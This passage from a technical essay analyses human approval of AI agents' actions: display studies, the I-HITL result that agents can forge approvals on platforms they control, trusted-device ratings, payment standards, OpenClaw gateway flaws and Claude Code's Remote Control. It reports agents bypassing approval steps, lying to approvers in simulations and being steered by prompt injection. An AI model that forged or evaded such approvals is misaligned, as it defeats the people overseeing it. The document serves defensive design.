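Without any approval step, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives this range. Its introduction gives 80% to 100%, but the results for individual models support the wider range, since Gemini's rate was 68%. The 100% comes from a model with only seven trials, and two of the five models account for 248 of the 293 trials. If the trials were spread evenly across the four conditions and 24 scenarios, about 40 attacks were tested against the full card. Zero successes in 40 independent attempts would still be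 consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

A more serious limitation is that a simulated confirmer replaced the human approver and followed a different rule in each condition. When shown the card, it refused every action with a high-risk warning and approved everything else. It never compared the recipient or amount with the task. When shown the ordinary prompt, which had no such warning, it refused only if the text contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the user's instruction.

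The experiment supports the conclusion that the risk gate and execution binding together caught every attack in the set. It can't show how much the card's display would help a person who had to notice a wrong account number without a warning. It therefore doesn't support Irshad and colleagues' broader claim that the card's more faithful evidence explains the whole gap between 72% and 0%.

The false-block rate also depends on which legitimate tasks were tested. In these tasks, either the form had no outside recipient or the user's instruction gave the recipient and amount. A finance manager would more likely write "pay the attached invoice" and leave the agent to find the account. The gate could then raise the same warning for honest and fraudulent payments, and a manager who sees a warning on every invoice will soon ignore them. The researchers acknowledge that their text matching may flag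 legitimate recipients, and suggest tracing where each value came from instead.

### When the display is true and the approver still gets it wrong

With any of these designs, an approver can still misunderstand a truthful display. Weng accepts this and compares the mediator to a hardware wallet, a small device that shows a cryptocurrency payment on its own screen. The wallet guarantees that the details are accurate, but the owner still has to understand them. Irshad and colleagues similarly say that they tested a property of the interface, and that measuring how often people catch attacks will require a study with people.

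This is a fair way to divide the research, because nobody can measure whether approvers understand the real action until a system shows it to them. But a company deciding how much to rely on its finance manager's approval needs to know both whether the system shows the real action and whether the manager understands it.

In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, the success of attacks depended heavily on what the approver read. They used 609 pairs of user tasks and hostile instructions from AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests for agents, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. When a simulated approver compared the display with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the display showed the agent's description and 3% if it showed a card generated from the real action. The attacks that still succeeded were all actions that the rules allowed without approval. When the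 approver believed the agent's text wherever it appeared, the card made no difference because it still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the success rate from 54% to 5%.

The team then used 15 language models as approvers, since some products already have models review actions. The models caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card. Leaving the agent's explanation on the card did not measurably hurt their performance. The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, but in 88 of those 103 refusals they objected to dummy text that the team had put in the test messages. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. Models that reliably read every field make good approvers for this kind of card, but their results are weak evidence of how well a manager with 30 invoices to approve would do.

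*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about people, from a study in which 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests. In one scenario, which resembles the payment example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The file name and recipient look fine, but the file contains the individual invoice rows. A display of that one action can be completely accurate and still omit the reason to refuse it.

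Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
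| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Exact details helped, but people who had them still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests, partly because two-thirds of the violations depended on earlier steps that the display didn't show. The last display in the table addressed this by quoting the user's original restriction and stating in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps. It cut unsafe approvals to less than half the rate for a short description, but decisions took twice as long and people refused harmless requests slightly more often.

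Even then, people approved seven of the 40 unsafe requests whose fault was visible in the action itself. The restriction and the offending detail were on the same screen, so a more accurate display would not have helped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with the last display, the same number as with the log.

The benefit of stating the consequence, rather than listing the same facts in a log, is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance. The volunteers weren't professional reviewers, and they saw far more unsafe requests than most approvers would. When nearly every request is harmless, approval fatigue is likely to make people less careful.

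An approver who relies on a stated consequence also has to trust the software that wrote it. If the software is wrong, a confidently worded sentence could mislead more people than a tedious log. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it and mark gaps in the record. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, detection fell from 86.2% to 63.8% when the software had only a partial record of the agent's actions.

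The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small models, blocking everything it flagged or couldn't assess cut runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. If a company can write its restriction as a rule, such as paying only accounts already on file, software should enforce the rule directly. The manager can then use those 33 seconds for payments that need judgement, such as a supplier's first invoice from a new bank.

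## Proving that a person gave the approval

The finance manager's approval reaches the bank as a message from the manager's computer, and an agent that controls the computer can send the same message. A truthful display and a hash check don't help if the agent sends the approval without asking the manager, so the bank needs evidence that a person gave it.

Breckenridge and colleagues formalise this problem in *I-HITL*, short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop". An approval step is inalienable if the agent can't take it away from the person. In the paper's experiments, agents bypassed approval steps that protected a spending limit, a shopping account and a file of credentials.

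The spending limit was on a cryptocurrency wallet from Circle, which emails a one-time code to the wallet's owner. The researchers reported the problem in September 2026, and Circle now warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. In an older version of its page, Circle noted only that an agent with inbox access could authenticate on the owner's behalf. Breckenridge and colleagues consider the warning sensible, but it leaves the owner responsible for keeping the code away from the agent.

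### Parties, channels and two properties

The model starts with three parties. The human approves the action on the platform, a computer that the agent fully controls. The service performs the action, and is assumed to be honest and to do exactly what the human approved. In the payment example, these are the finance manager, the manager's computer and the bank. The manager has no direct line to the bank, so everything they exchange passes through the computer.

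A channel carries messages in one direction between two parties. Its label describes what an adversary can do:

| Label | Can the adversary read messages? | Can the adversary send false ones? |
|---|---|---|
| ins (insecure) | Yes | Yes |
| auth (authentic) | Yes | No |
| conf (confidential) | No | Yes |
| sec (secure) | No | No |

On a confidential channel, anyone can send a message, but only the intended recipient can read it. An authentic channel lets readers verify who sent a message, though anyone may be able to read it.

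An I-HITL protocol begins with enrolment, which gives the service a key for checking later approvals. Each approval then produces a proof for one message, and the service uses the key to accept or reject that proof. The protocol must have two properties:

- *Completeness*: if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the human approves a message, the service accepts the proof.
- *Approval-binding*: as before, the service accepts a proof only for a message that the human saw and approved.

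Completeness rules out a design that is safe only because it rejects everything. Approval-binding has to hold under much harsher conditions, where the agent can interfere from the start of enrolment, open any number of approval sessions, and choose which requests the human agrees to. If the manager approves 50 stationery orders, the agent must not be able to turn any of those approvals into a €4,200 transfer.

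### Why the agent's platform can't supply the proof

With only these three parties, no complete protocol is approval-binding. The proof is short.

Suppose the bank has a complete protocol. The agent runs a copy of the manager's side inside the computer. During enrolment, the agent gives this copy everything the bank meant for the manager and returns the copy's replies to the bank. Later, the agent requests a payment and has the copy approve the payment. The bank receives exactly the messages that a real approval would have produced, so it accepts, by completeness. But the real manager has seen no request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

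The copy works because the manager starts with no secret that the agent lacks. If the manager and the bank agree on a password through the computer, the agent has it too. If they agree on it at a bank branch, the theorem no longer applies, because the branch is a fourth party outside the agent's control. Even then, the agent learns the password the first time the manager types it into the computer.

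The proof holds even if the person can do cryptography, which Breckenridge and colleagues otherwise assume people can't do. Adding a second window or a sterner warning on the same computer doesn't change the result either.

### What a trusted device must add

The researchers therefore add a trusted entity that is honest and outside the agent's control. It can be a phone, a hardware wallet or the bank branch, but a device is more practical for everyday approvals.

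Write H for the human, S for the service, T for the trusted device and ℓ(X→Y) for the label on the channel from X to Y. A complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- Approver condition: ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}
- Service condition: ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

The device must be able to show the approver something the agent can't read, or receive something from the approver that the agent can't forge. It must also be able to receive a secret from the service, or send the service something the agent can't forge.

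If the approver condition fails, the agent can read whatever the device shows and answer in the manager's place. If the service condition fails, the agent can run an imitation of the device and enrol the imitation with the bank.

Secrecy alone can satisfy the approver condition, without a trusted button. Suppose the device shows the €4,200 payment and a fresh random code on a screen the agent can't see. To approve, the manager types the code into the computer, and the agent passes it to the device. The device signs only the payment it showed alongside that code. The agent can't approve the payment before the manager does, because it doesn't know the code until the manager types it, and the code doesn't work for any other payment.

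A second device has no special value if the computer already has a prompt that the agent can't alter or answer. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, a key on the user's phone signs a hash of the action. They found no measurable benefit from using the phone instead of a trusted prompt on the same machine. A phone is useful when the computer can't provide such a prompt, as in Breckenridge and colleagues' model, where the agent controls the whole computer.

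### One enrolment and one approval

Suppose the trusted device is the finance manager's phone. Enrolment takes four steps:

1. The bank sends the phone a random challenge.
2. The phone generates two linked keys. The signing key stays in its secure hardware, and the verification key lets others check its signatures.
3. The phone sends the bank the verification key, along with signed evidence that the key comes from genuine hardware and that the right app controls it. The evidence includes the challenge, so the agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier enrolment.
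4. The bank checks the evidence and stores the verification key.

When the agent requests the transfer, the approval goes as follows:

1. The bank sends the phone a message with the amount, the payee, the account number and a one-time value.
2. The phone displays the message.
3. The manager presents a fingerprint, and the phone signs the message.
4. The bank checks the signature against its own copy of the message and makes the payment.

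The messages between the bank and the phone can pass through the manager's computer. If the agent changes the account number on the way to the phone, the manager sees the changed number, and the bank rejects any signature on it. The agent can also drop the request, but then the bank doesn't pay.

The evidence at enrolment makes the channel from the phone to the bank authentic, which satisfies the service condition. The fingerprint and the display together make the channel from the manager to the phone authentic, which satisfies the approver condition.

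### Keys, displays and inputs

A device maker can claim that its product does all this, but the bank can't see the device. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore credit each device only with properties that the service can verify.

The service condition depends on the device's key. Attestation is signed evidence from a device's maker about where a key is held and what software is using it. Without attestation, the bank can't distinguish the manager's key from one the agent just made. Attestation can also show whether the owner can copy the key out of the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets allow this so that a customer who loses the wallet doesn't lose the money. The researchers call a key "encumbered" if its owner has no way to let the agent use it. This is stricter than being non-extractable, because an owner may be able to let an agent use a key without copying it.

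The approver condition depends on the display and the input. A display is trusted if the agent can't imitate it or draw over it, and private if the agent can't read it. An input is trusted if software can't operate it. An ordinary phone touchscreen isn't trusted, because accessibility features let one app tap buttons in another, but a fingerprint sensor is, because its reading goes straight to secure hardware.

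A trusted button needs a trusted display. Without one, the agent could show the manager a €20 stationery order on the computer while the device signs the €4,200 transfer, even though the manager's press is genuine. With a trusted display, one press is enough, which matches the older result about a single trustworthy bit of input. A trusted keypad works even without a trusted display, because the manager types the payment details on it.

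### Which devices qualify

Existing products get the following ratings on these tests. "Strong" and "weak" are explained below, and "neither" means that the service can't rule out that the agent gave the approval, even if the approver is honest.

| Device or method | Display | Input | Key | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a bank-issued token with a screen | Trusted, private | Trusted | Attested, encumbered | Strong |
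| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | Trusted, private | Trusted | Attested, encumbered | Strong |
| Countersign phone app | Trusted, but other apps may read it | Trusted (biometric) | Attested, encumbered | Strong |
| Bank-card reader | Trusted, private | Trusted keypad | Written by the bank, but the customer can lend it | Weak |
| FIDO2 security key | None | Trusted button | Attested, encumbered | Neither |
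| World app | Trusted for registered actions | Untrusted tap | Attested, encumbered if the service demands proof | Neither |
| Push-approval app | Trusted, but other apps may read it | Trusted in its best configuration | Encumbered, but not attested to the service | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Doesn't show the action | None | Shared secret the agent may have seen | Neither |
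| Code by text message or email | Untrusted | Untrusted | None | Neither |

Emailed codes fail both conditions. The agent may be able to read the inbox, the approver types the code into the agent's platform, and the service has no key to check. Keeping the agent out of the inbox would help, but the service couldn't verify that the company had done so. If the code isn't tied to one payment, the agent could also use it for a different one once the approver types it in.

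Authenticator apps, such as Google Authenticator, calculate a six-digit code from the time or a counter and a secret they share with the service. The service usually shows the secret as a QR code on the computer's screen during setup. An agent that sees the QR code can generate every later six-digit code. The app also never shows the action being approved, so even a code from an honest approver isn't evidence that the person agreed to that action.

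FIDO2 security keys, such as YubiKeys, are small devices that people plug into a computer or tap against it to log in. They meet the service condition because the maker attests the signing key and nobody can export it. They fail the approver condition because they have no screen, so the approver relies on the agent's computer to show what the device is signing. A security key's signature is good evidence that someone touched the device, which is useful for logins, but it doesn't show much about which payment the person meant to approve.

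Push-approval apps have the opposite problem. Breckenridge and colleagues use Duo Mobile as their example because any service can use it to request approval of an arbitrary action. They assume its strongest configuration, which requires a biometric check, allows no fallback to text messages or codes, and ties what the app signs to what it displays. In this configuration, the app meets the approver condition. But the computer shows an activation code during enrolment, and an agent that reads it can enrol its own key. Recent Android versions appear to send Duo evidence about the key, but the service never receives that evidence.

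On Android, a service could get strong protection if it trusted Duo to check that evidence, show the right text and report the answer honestly, but it couldn't verify that Duo had done so or prove it to anyone else. Ordinary configurations are weaker because approvers typically tap the screen, which software can imitate, and many apps fall back to text messages or backup codes. The app also signs an identifier for the request instead of the action's text, a limitation it shares with Claude Code's five-letter ID.

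World's app, which uses an iris scan to verify that each user is a unique person, comes close for a different reason. Its key is attested and encumbered if the service requires optional evidence from the phone. However, users confirm with a tap on the screen by default, and the proof sent to the service doesn't cover the description the approver reads. A draft change would record whether the app made a biometric check. With that change and the optional evidence, the researchers would rate the app strong for actions that the service has registered in advance.

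The hardware wallets qualify because they have their own screens and buttons, and agents can't run code on them. Ledger's devices also hold a company-certified key that never leaves the secure chip. But the installed app controls what the device displays and signs, and none of Ledger's released apps provides this kind of approval. The strong rating is for an app that the researchers wrote, so buying a Ledger wallet isn't enough.

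The paper describes the bank-card reader's key inconsistently. The ratings table marks the key as attested, while the appendix calls it unattested and explains that the bank wrote it onto the card. The appendix makes more sense. The issuing bank doesn't need a manufacturer's certificate for a key it created and delivered. Other services lack that assurance, so the weak rating applies only to approvals that the issuing bank checks.

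### When the approver wants to delegate

Weak I-HITL protects an honest approver from the agent. Strong I-HITL also works when the approver tries to hand the decision to the agent.

Suppose the finance manager is tired of approving invoices. If the card reader connects to the computer, the manager could leave the card inserted and give the agent the PIN. The bank would still receive valid codes and couldn't tell that the manager had stopped looking at the payments. A Ledger device running the researchers' app would require the manager to press its buttons for each payment, because no PIN or recovery phrase would let the agent approve alone.

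The bank may want this for accountability as well as fraud prevention. Under weak I-HITL, a manager who approved a bad payment can blame the agent, and the bank may be unable to disprove the claim. Strong I-HITL rules out that excuse. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that regulators could use strong I-HITL to define and verify the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, although they accept that a signature isn't evidence that the person paid due attention.

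Even strong I-HITL doesn't stop every form of delegation. A manager could press the button without reading, give the device to a colleague, or build a machine that presses it. A biometric check on each approval would stop the colleague from approving in the manager's place. The researchers exclude button-pressing machines because building one takes effort, and a manager who did so could hardly claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge.

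Weak I-HITL may be enough for an individual protecting a personal account, but a company that requires approval because it doesn't fully trust its own staff needs the strong form.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that ordinary phones can provide strong I-HITL. The core logic takes about 1,000 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app, and the team tested it on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. (*counter-sign*, a protocol that Kumaresan (2026), in *counter-sign*, proposes for authorising agents' actions, is a separate project.)

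On Android, the phone creates the signing key in secure hardware, which requires a biometric check for each use. Google's certificate lets the service verify both facts. Countersign also has Google confirm, for every approval, that the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified. The app blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen.

Android's secure hardware can verify that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. An attacker who has taken over the operating system undetected could therefore show the manager one payment and have them sign another. Google once offered Protected Confirmation, in which isolated hardware displayed the request and signed a hash of it. Google withdrew support because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. Bringing it back would probably improve approvals more than adding another warning dialog.

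iOS needs stronger assumptions. Apple certifies that the app and the device are genuine but not that the operating system is intact, so the service can't detect a jailbroken phone, one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions. Apple's certificate also doesn't cover the biometric requirement, which the service has to trust the app to apply. The strong rating for iPhones therefore holds only if the operating system is intact.

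Phone attestation also shows the device's state at only one moment. Countersign's iPhone evidence dates from enrolment, which may be years before the approval. Android's fresh verdicts reduce this gap, but the phone measures its system software only when it starts up, so a later compromise can go undetected until the next restart.

The Ledger version doesn't rely on a phone's operating system. The secure chip controls the touchscreen on the Flex and Stax. On the Nano X, it checks the software of the component that runs the screen and buttons. The approver still has to trust Ledger and carry another device. That seems reasonable for a finance manager who approves large payments, but a developer who approves 40 shell commands a day may well refuse.

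All three versions leave some problems to the service. Attestation shows that a genuine device holds the key but not who owns the device, so an outside attacker could try to enrol their own phone in the manager's name. Breckenridge and colleagues treat linking the person to the device as a separate task for the service, which could, for example, enrol the phone from a session that the manager opened before the agent had any control over the computer.

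Losing a phone raises the same issue. Countersign has no backup for the signing key, because a backup would let the owner share the key with the agent. The manager has to enrol a new phone instead, and a bank that enrols phones casually over the telephone would undo much of the protection.

Countersign signs the exact text that its app displays, but the researchers don't study how services should write that text. Invisible or direction-changing characters, which Claude Code strips from its previews, could presumably mislead a Countersign approver too. Attestation can also reduce privacy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-backed agent approvals that its developers have not yet built, acknowledges that different services could use attestation evidence to link the same device's activity.

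The approach needs a service outside the agent's control. A bank already is one, but an AI developer whose agents work on the systems that run and supervise them would have to create one, perhaps in isolated hardware, before adding an approval device. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this as an open problem, and it matters most for agents that could interfere with their own oversight.

### How payment confirmation compares

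Banks had already separated logging in from approving a transaction. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2 keys, describes "transaction confirmation" as evidence that a customer intended a particular payment, such as $1,000 to a named company for a named product. The European Commission says it requires codes tied to an amount and a payee because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

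The EU rule resembles approval-binding for one narrow kind of message. A bank-card reader implements the rule by having the customer type in the details and the card calculate a code from them. For a shell command, the approval has to cover the whole action.

According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the authentication code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees. If the code covered only those details, software could move €1,000 from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total or the list of names. A company whose agent pays 30 invoices at once should tie the approval to the amount of each payment.

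Simple hardware also limits what a code can cover. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, some tokens accept only digits. They can't calculate a code from a full international account number, which also contains letters. Agents' actions may include file paths and email addresses, so a device with a proper screen is more practical than one that makes the approver retype everything.

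### Standards for approving agents' actions

Login standards already allow approval on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way for a service to ask a login provider to contact the user's phone directly. The request can include a "binding message", a short text shown on both devices so the user can see that both belong to the same transaction. The message is optional and may be just a random code. A matching code helps a customer at a petrol pump confirm that the request on their phone came from that pump, but if an agent controls one of the screens, the code doesn't show what action the agent is requesting.

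Newer proposals add the missing pieces separately. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) covers the description of the action. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets software act on someone's account by presenting an access token. In this draft, the bank responds to the agent's request with a signed description of the payment. The agent must pass this description unchanged to the authorisation server, which issues access tokens, and the server must check the bank's signature before seeking approval.

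If the approver agrees, the server issues a token for that payment only. The token may cover less than the bank described, but never more. In the draft's example of a £5,000 payment, the request expires after five minutes and the token after two. Banks should accept a token only once for a high-impact action. The example names the payee but omits the payee's account number, so a bank that copied the example exactly would leave out the fact most likely to expose a doctored invoice.

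The draft doesn't specify which device the approver must use. The server may supply a web address where the approver can respond. If the manager opens it on the computer the agent controls, the agent can answer in the manager's place. Breckenridge and colleagues make the same objection to agent authorisation schemes in general. A signed description protects the request from tampering by the agent, but the approver still needs a device that meets both conditions of the theorem.

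Two other drafts deal with the device. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026) links the 2021 login standard to registered and attested phones. The IETF's *OASNT* (2026) is closer to Countersign. The user's device displays the text, gets the user's approval and signs with a hardware-held key that an enrolment service has checked once. The party about to perform the action then uses its own record to recompute what the signature should cover. These are early drafts, and companies shouldn't assume that any of them will become a standard in its present form.

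Other schemes require the service to trust an intermediary. *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposal from iProov, a biometrics company, in which a provider vouches that a person was present and approved a specific action. A small service could find this much easier than checking phone certificates itself. As with Duo, though, the service depends on the provider's honesty and on how the provider obtained the approval.

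The payments industry is also working on permission that people give in advance. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced work on agent authentication and payments. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payment specifications will draw on Google's AP2, which standardises how a customer's consent is expressed, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which standardises the evidence of it. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, notes that customers may consent before the agent acts. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes related work by EMVCo, a card-standards body, to let participants in a card payment see what the customer authorised.

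Advance consent and approval-binding prove different things. If the finance manager authorises an agent to pay up to €500 per invoice for a month, a signed record of that authorisation can show whether a €480 payment was within the limit, but not that the manager saw the payment or would have agreed to it. Advance consent may still be better for routine bills because the manager has fewer requests to read. For the €4,200 transfer, the company's own rule requires a specific decision on that payment, and the bank needs proof of that decision.

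## Listening gateways and outbound polling

A finance manager who is away from the office may want to do more than approve a payment. To give the invoice agent a new task, change its settings or stop it, the manager needs a connection to the computer where the agent runs. Either end can open that connection.

A listening gateway is a control service that waits for connections on a port, a numbered address where other programs can reach it. It has to check whether each caller may give orders. With outbound polling, the agent's computer opens every connection itself and looks for instructions on a server. The manager's phone connects to the same server, so neither device has to accept incoming connections.

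OpenClaw uses a listening gateway, and Claude Code's Remote Control feature uses outbound polling.

### Four failed assumptions in OpenClaw's gateway

OpenClaw's gateway passes on approvals. It also handles logins, stores settings, manages chat sessions and sends commands to connected phones and computers, the company Oasis Security explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking*. The gateway therefore combines most of the control plane in a single program. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) identifies this close coupling of login and execution as a risk in itself, because someone who gets past the login can also change the rules that restrict the agent.

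*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 of them, more than any other part, and 54 of those were critical or high in severity. The total partly reflects an increase in the number of researchers looking for flaws as the project's reporting process matured.

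Four of the gateway advisories involve assumptions that the designers of any listening service might make:

| Failed assumption | Advisory published (2026) | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| The address that receives a token belongs to the real gateway | 2 February | 2026.1.29 |
| A connection that includes a token has a valid one | 17 February | 2026.2.2 |
| A connection from the same machine comes from its owner | 3 March | 2026.2.25 |
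| A client that knows the shared password can state its own privileges | 13 March | 2026.3.12 |

The February token flaw was in the web page that operators use to control the gateway. The page stores a token that works like a password. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the page would accept a new gateway address from outside and send the token there without asking the user. Whoever received the token could act as the operator, so the guarantee of an authorised answer failed. Containment failed too, because an operator can lift the agent's restrictions and run commands on the machine. Users now have to confirm any new address.

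Limiting the gateway to connections from its own machine didn't prevent this leak, because the user's browser sent the token out. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (4 February 2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. It advised people who might have exposed a token to update OpenClaw and replace the token, which is sensible because an update doesn't take back a token someone else already has.

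The identity flaw also affected who could give orders. Each device that connects to OpenClaw normally has its own key, and the owner approves the device once by pairing it. OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026) reports that the gateway could skip this check for any connection that included a token, even an invalid one. The gateway now skips the check only after validating the token or password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but it mattered only where untrusted people could reach the gateway and Tailscale, a private-network service, could authorise a connection without the shared secret.

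OpenClaw's designers also treated connections from the same machine leniently. The gateway didn't limit wrong password guesses on these connections and could pair some devices without asking. But a website open in the owner's browser also connects from that machine, so a hostile site could obtain an operator's session if the password was easy to guess. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) calls the problem "serious, but conditional" for that reason. The fix checks which website a browser connection comes from, limits wrong guesses from browsers and stops them from pairing silently.

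The privilege flaw meant that the gateway didn't limit what some clients could do after logging in. OpenClaw divides an operator's powers into scopes, such as reading, approving and administering. GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026) explains that certain clients that logged in with the shared token or password could claim the administrator's scope, and the gateway accepted the claim without checking it against any record of its own. An attacker needed the token or password first, but a client meant for a narrow job could then act as an administrator. The gateway now removes any scopes that the server hasn't tied to such a client.

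### The same assumptions came back

OpenClaw had already fixed one form of the privilege flaw before the March advisory. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), version 2026.2.25 stopped unapproved devices from assigning themselves administrator privileges. Averlon's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* describes a third form, fixed in version 2026.3.25, in which a device with read-only permission could reconnect locally and become an administrator.

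A fourth vulnerability appeared in GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026) on 2 July. It affected gateways that rely on a separate server (a trusted proxy) to identify users. Corgea, a security company, lists 2026.5.18 as the first stable version with the fix.

The problem of unverified addresses also recurred. On 31 March, GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) reported that remote set-up had accepted gateways it found on the network without asking the user to confirm them. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a feature that could send gateway credentials to a local address supplied by the language model. An agent misled by prompt injection could therefore have influenced where the credentials to its own control plane were sent.

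*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* links recurring flaws partly to "decentralized trust boundaries", meaning that separate parts of the program decide whom to trust. Fixing one part doesn't fix the others. It would probably be safer for every type of connection to go through a single piece of code that assigns each client's privileges from the server's own records.

OpenClaw's present defaults are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway on an ordinary computer accepts only local connections unless the owner changes the setting. Without a configured login, it rejects connections and won't start with wider access. In a container (an isolated package that many companies use to run server software), it listens on every network address by default, so the surrounding network determines who can reach it.

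Many owners evidently expose their gateways. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of roughly 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 30,000 of them with material security risks and more than 15,000 directly exploitable. These figures are second-hand and may be imprecise.

By design, OpenClaw still automatically approves most new devices that connect directly from the same machine, and the shared token or password still gives full operator powers to any program that connects over ordinary web requests, even if the program asks for less. A company that wants its bookkeeper to have fewer powers than its administrator therefore shouldn't give them the same token or password. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for groups that don't fully trust one another.

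### How Remote Control works

Remote Control lets a developer follow and direct a Claude Code session from the Claude phone app or a web browser. The session itself keeps running on the developer's computer. Anthropic describes a connection with four parts:

1. *Registration.* When the developer starts Remote Control, Claude Code contacts Anthropic's servers and registers the session.
2. *Polling.* Claude Code asks the servers for work. It makes only outbound requests and never opens an inbound port.
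3. *Routing.* When the developer opens the session on a phone, Anthropic's server passes messages between the phone and the computer over a streaming connection, which stays open so that messages don't have to wait for the next poll.
4. *Storage.* The server keeps a transcript of the session, including the developer's messages, Claude's responses and the agent's use of tools.

The connection uses several short-lived credentials, each with a single purpose and its own expiry. Anthropic says this limits the damage from any one stolen credential. By comparison, OpenClaw's shared token gives broad powers until the owner replaces it.

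Stored transcripts let the developer switch devices and let a session recover after the network drops. But an intruder who gained access to the server could read them without touching the developer's computer. A debugging transcript might include source code or customer records that a tool printed. Organisations that use Anthropic's zero-data-retention option or its configuration for US health-privacy law can't turn on Remote Control. On other Team and Enterprise plans, it stays off until an owner enables it.

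Running the session locally avoids copying all of the developer's files to the cloud, but Remote Control doesn't add a sandbox to restrict what a program can access. An instruction that reaches the session can affect the developer's real files, within the limits of Claude Code's permission rules and any sandbox the developer has turned on.

### Trusted Devices and the 18-hour limit

By default, someone signed in to the developer's Claude account can direct the session. Trusted Devices, an optional feature in beta, also requires them to use an enrolled phone, browser or desktop app and to have signed in within the last 18 hours.

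Each enrolled device has its own credential. Anthropic offers enrolment only shortly after a full sign-in, so nobody can use an old session left open on a shared computer to enrol that computer. After 18 hours, the developer can renew the sign-in with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. The check happens on the device, and Anthropic stores the device's public key but no biometric data.

The computer that runs Claude Code gets its credential automatically when the developer signs in there, so the feature mainly protects the remote end. Someone who already controls the computer doesn't need Remote Control to reach the agent.

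Trusted Devices is off by default, and turning it on doesn't apply the device requirement to sessions that are already running. Suppose an administrator learns that someone has stolen a developer's password and turns the feature on at 10:00. A session that began at 9:00 can still accept instructions from an unenrolled device that afternoon. The administrator therefore needs to end and restart existing sessions, and should also use the "Sign out everywhere" control, which revokes a member's sessions and enrolled devices.

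OpenClaw's developers faced a similar problem with access that changes during a task. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an audit by the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, none critical, which OpenClaw has since fixed. One lesson was that withdrawing someone's access must also apply to work already under way. Checking permission only at the start of a session is easier, but an agent's session can last for hours.

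The 18-hour limit also means that if someone takes an unlocked phone an hour after its owner signed in, the sign-in remains valid for another 17 hours. The owner can revoke the phone's credential immediately by removing the phone in the account settings, but first has to notice the loss.

A recent sign-in shows that the right person was probably present within the last 18 hours, but it doesn't tie that person to a particular action. Countersign, the phone app by Breckenridge and colleagues, makes that link by requiring a fingerprint for each payment. Asking for a fingerprint before every message would make Remote Control tiresome to use, so a fair compromise would be to ask for one only before consequential actions.

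### What closing inbound ports changes

If a computer has no listening service, a stranger who searches the internet for gateways has nothing to log in to. Three of the four OpenClaw flaws in the table concern how the gateway handled incoming connections, and closing the port removes that route into the machine.

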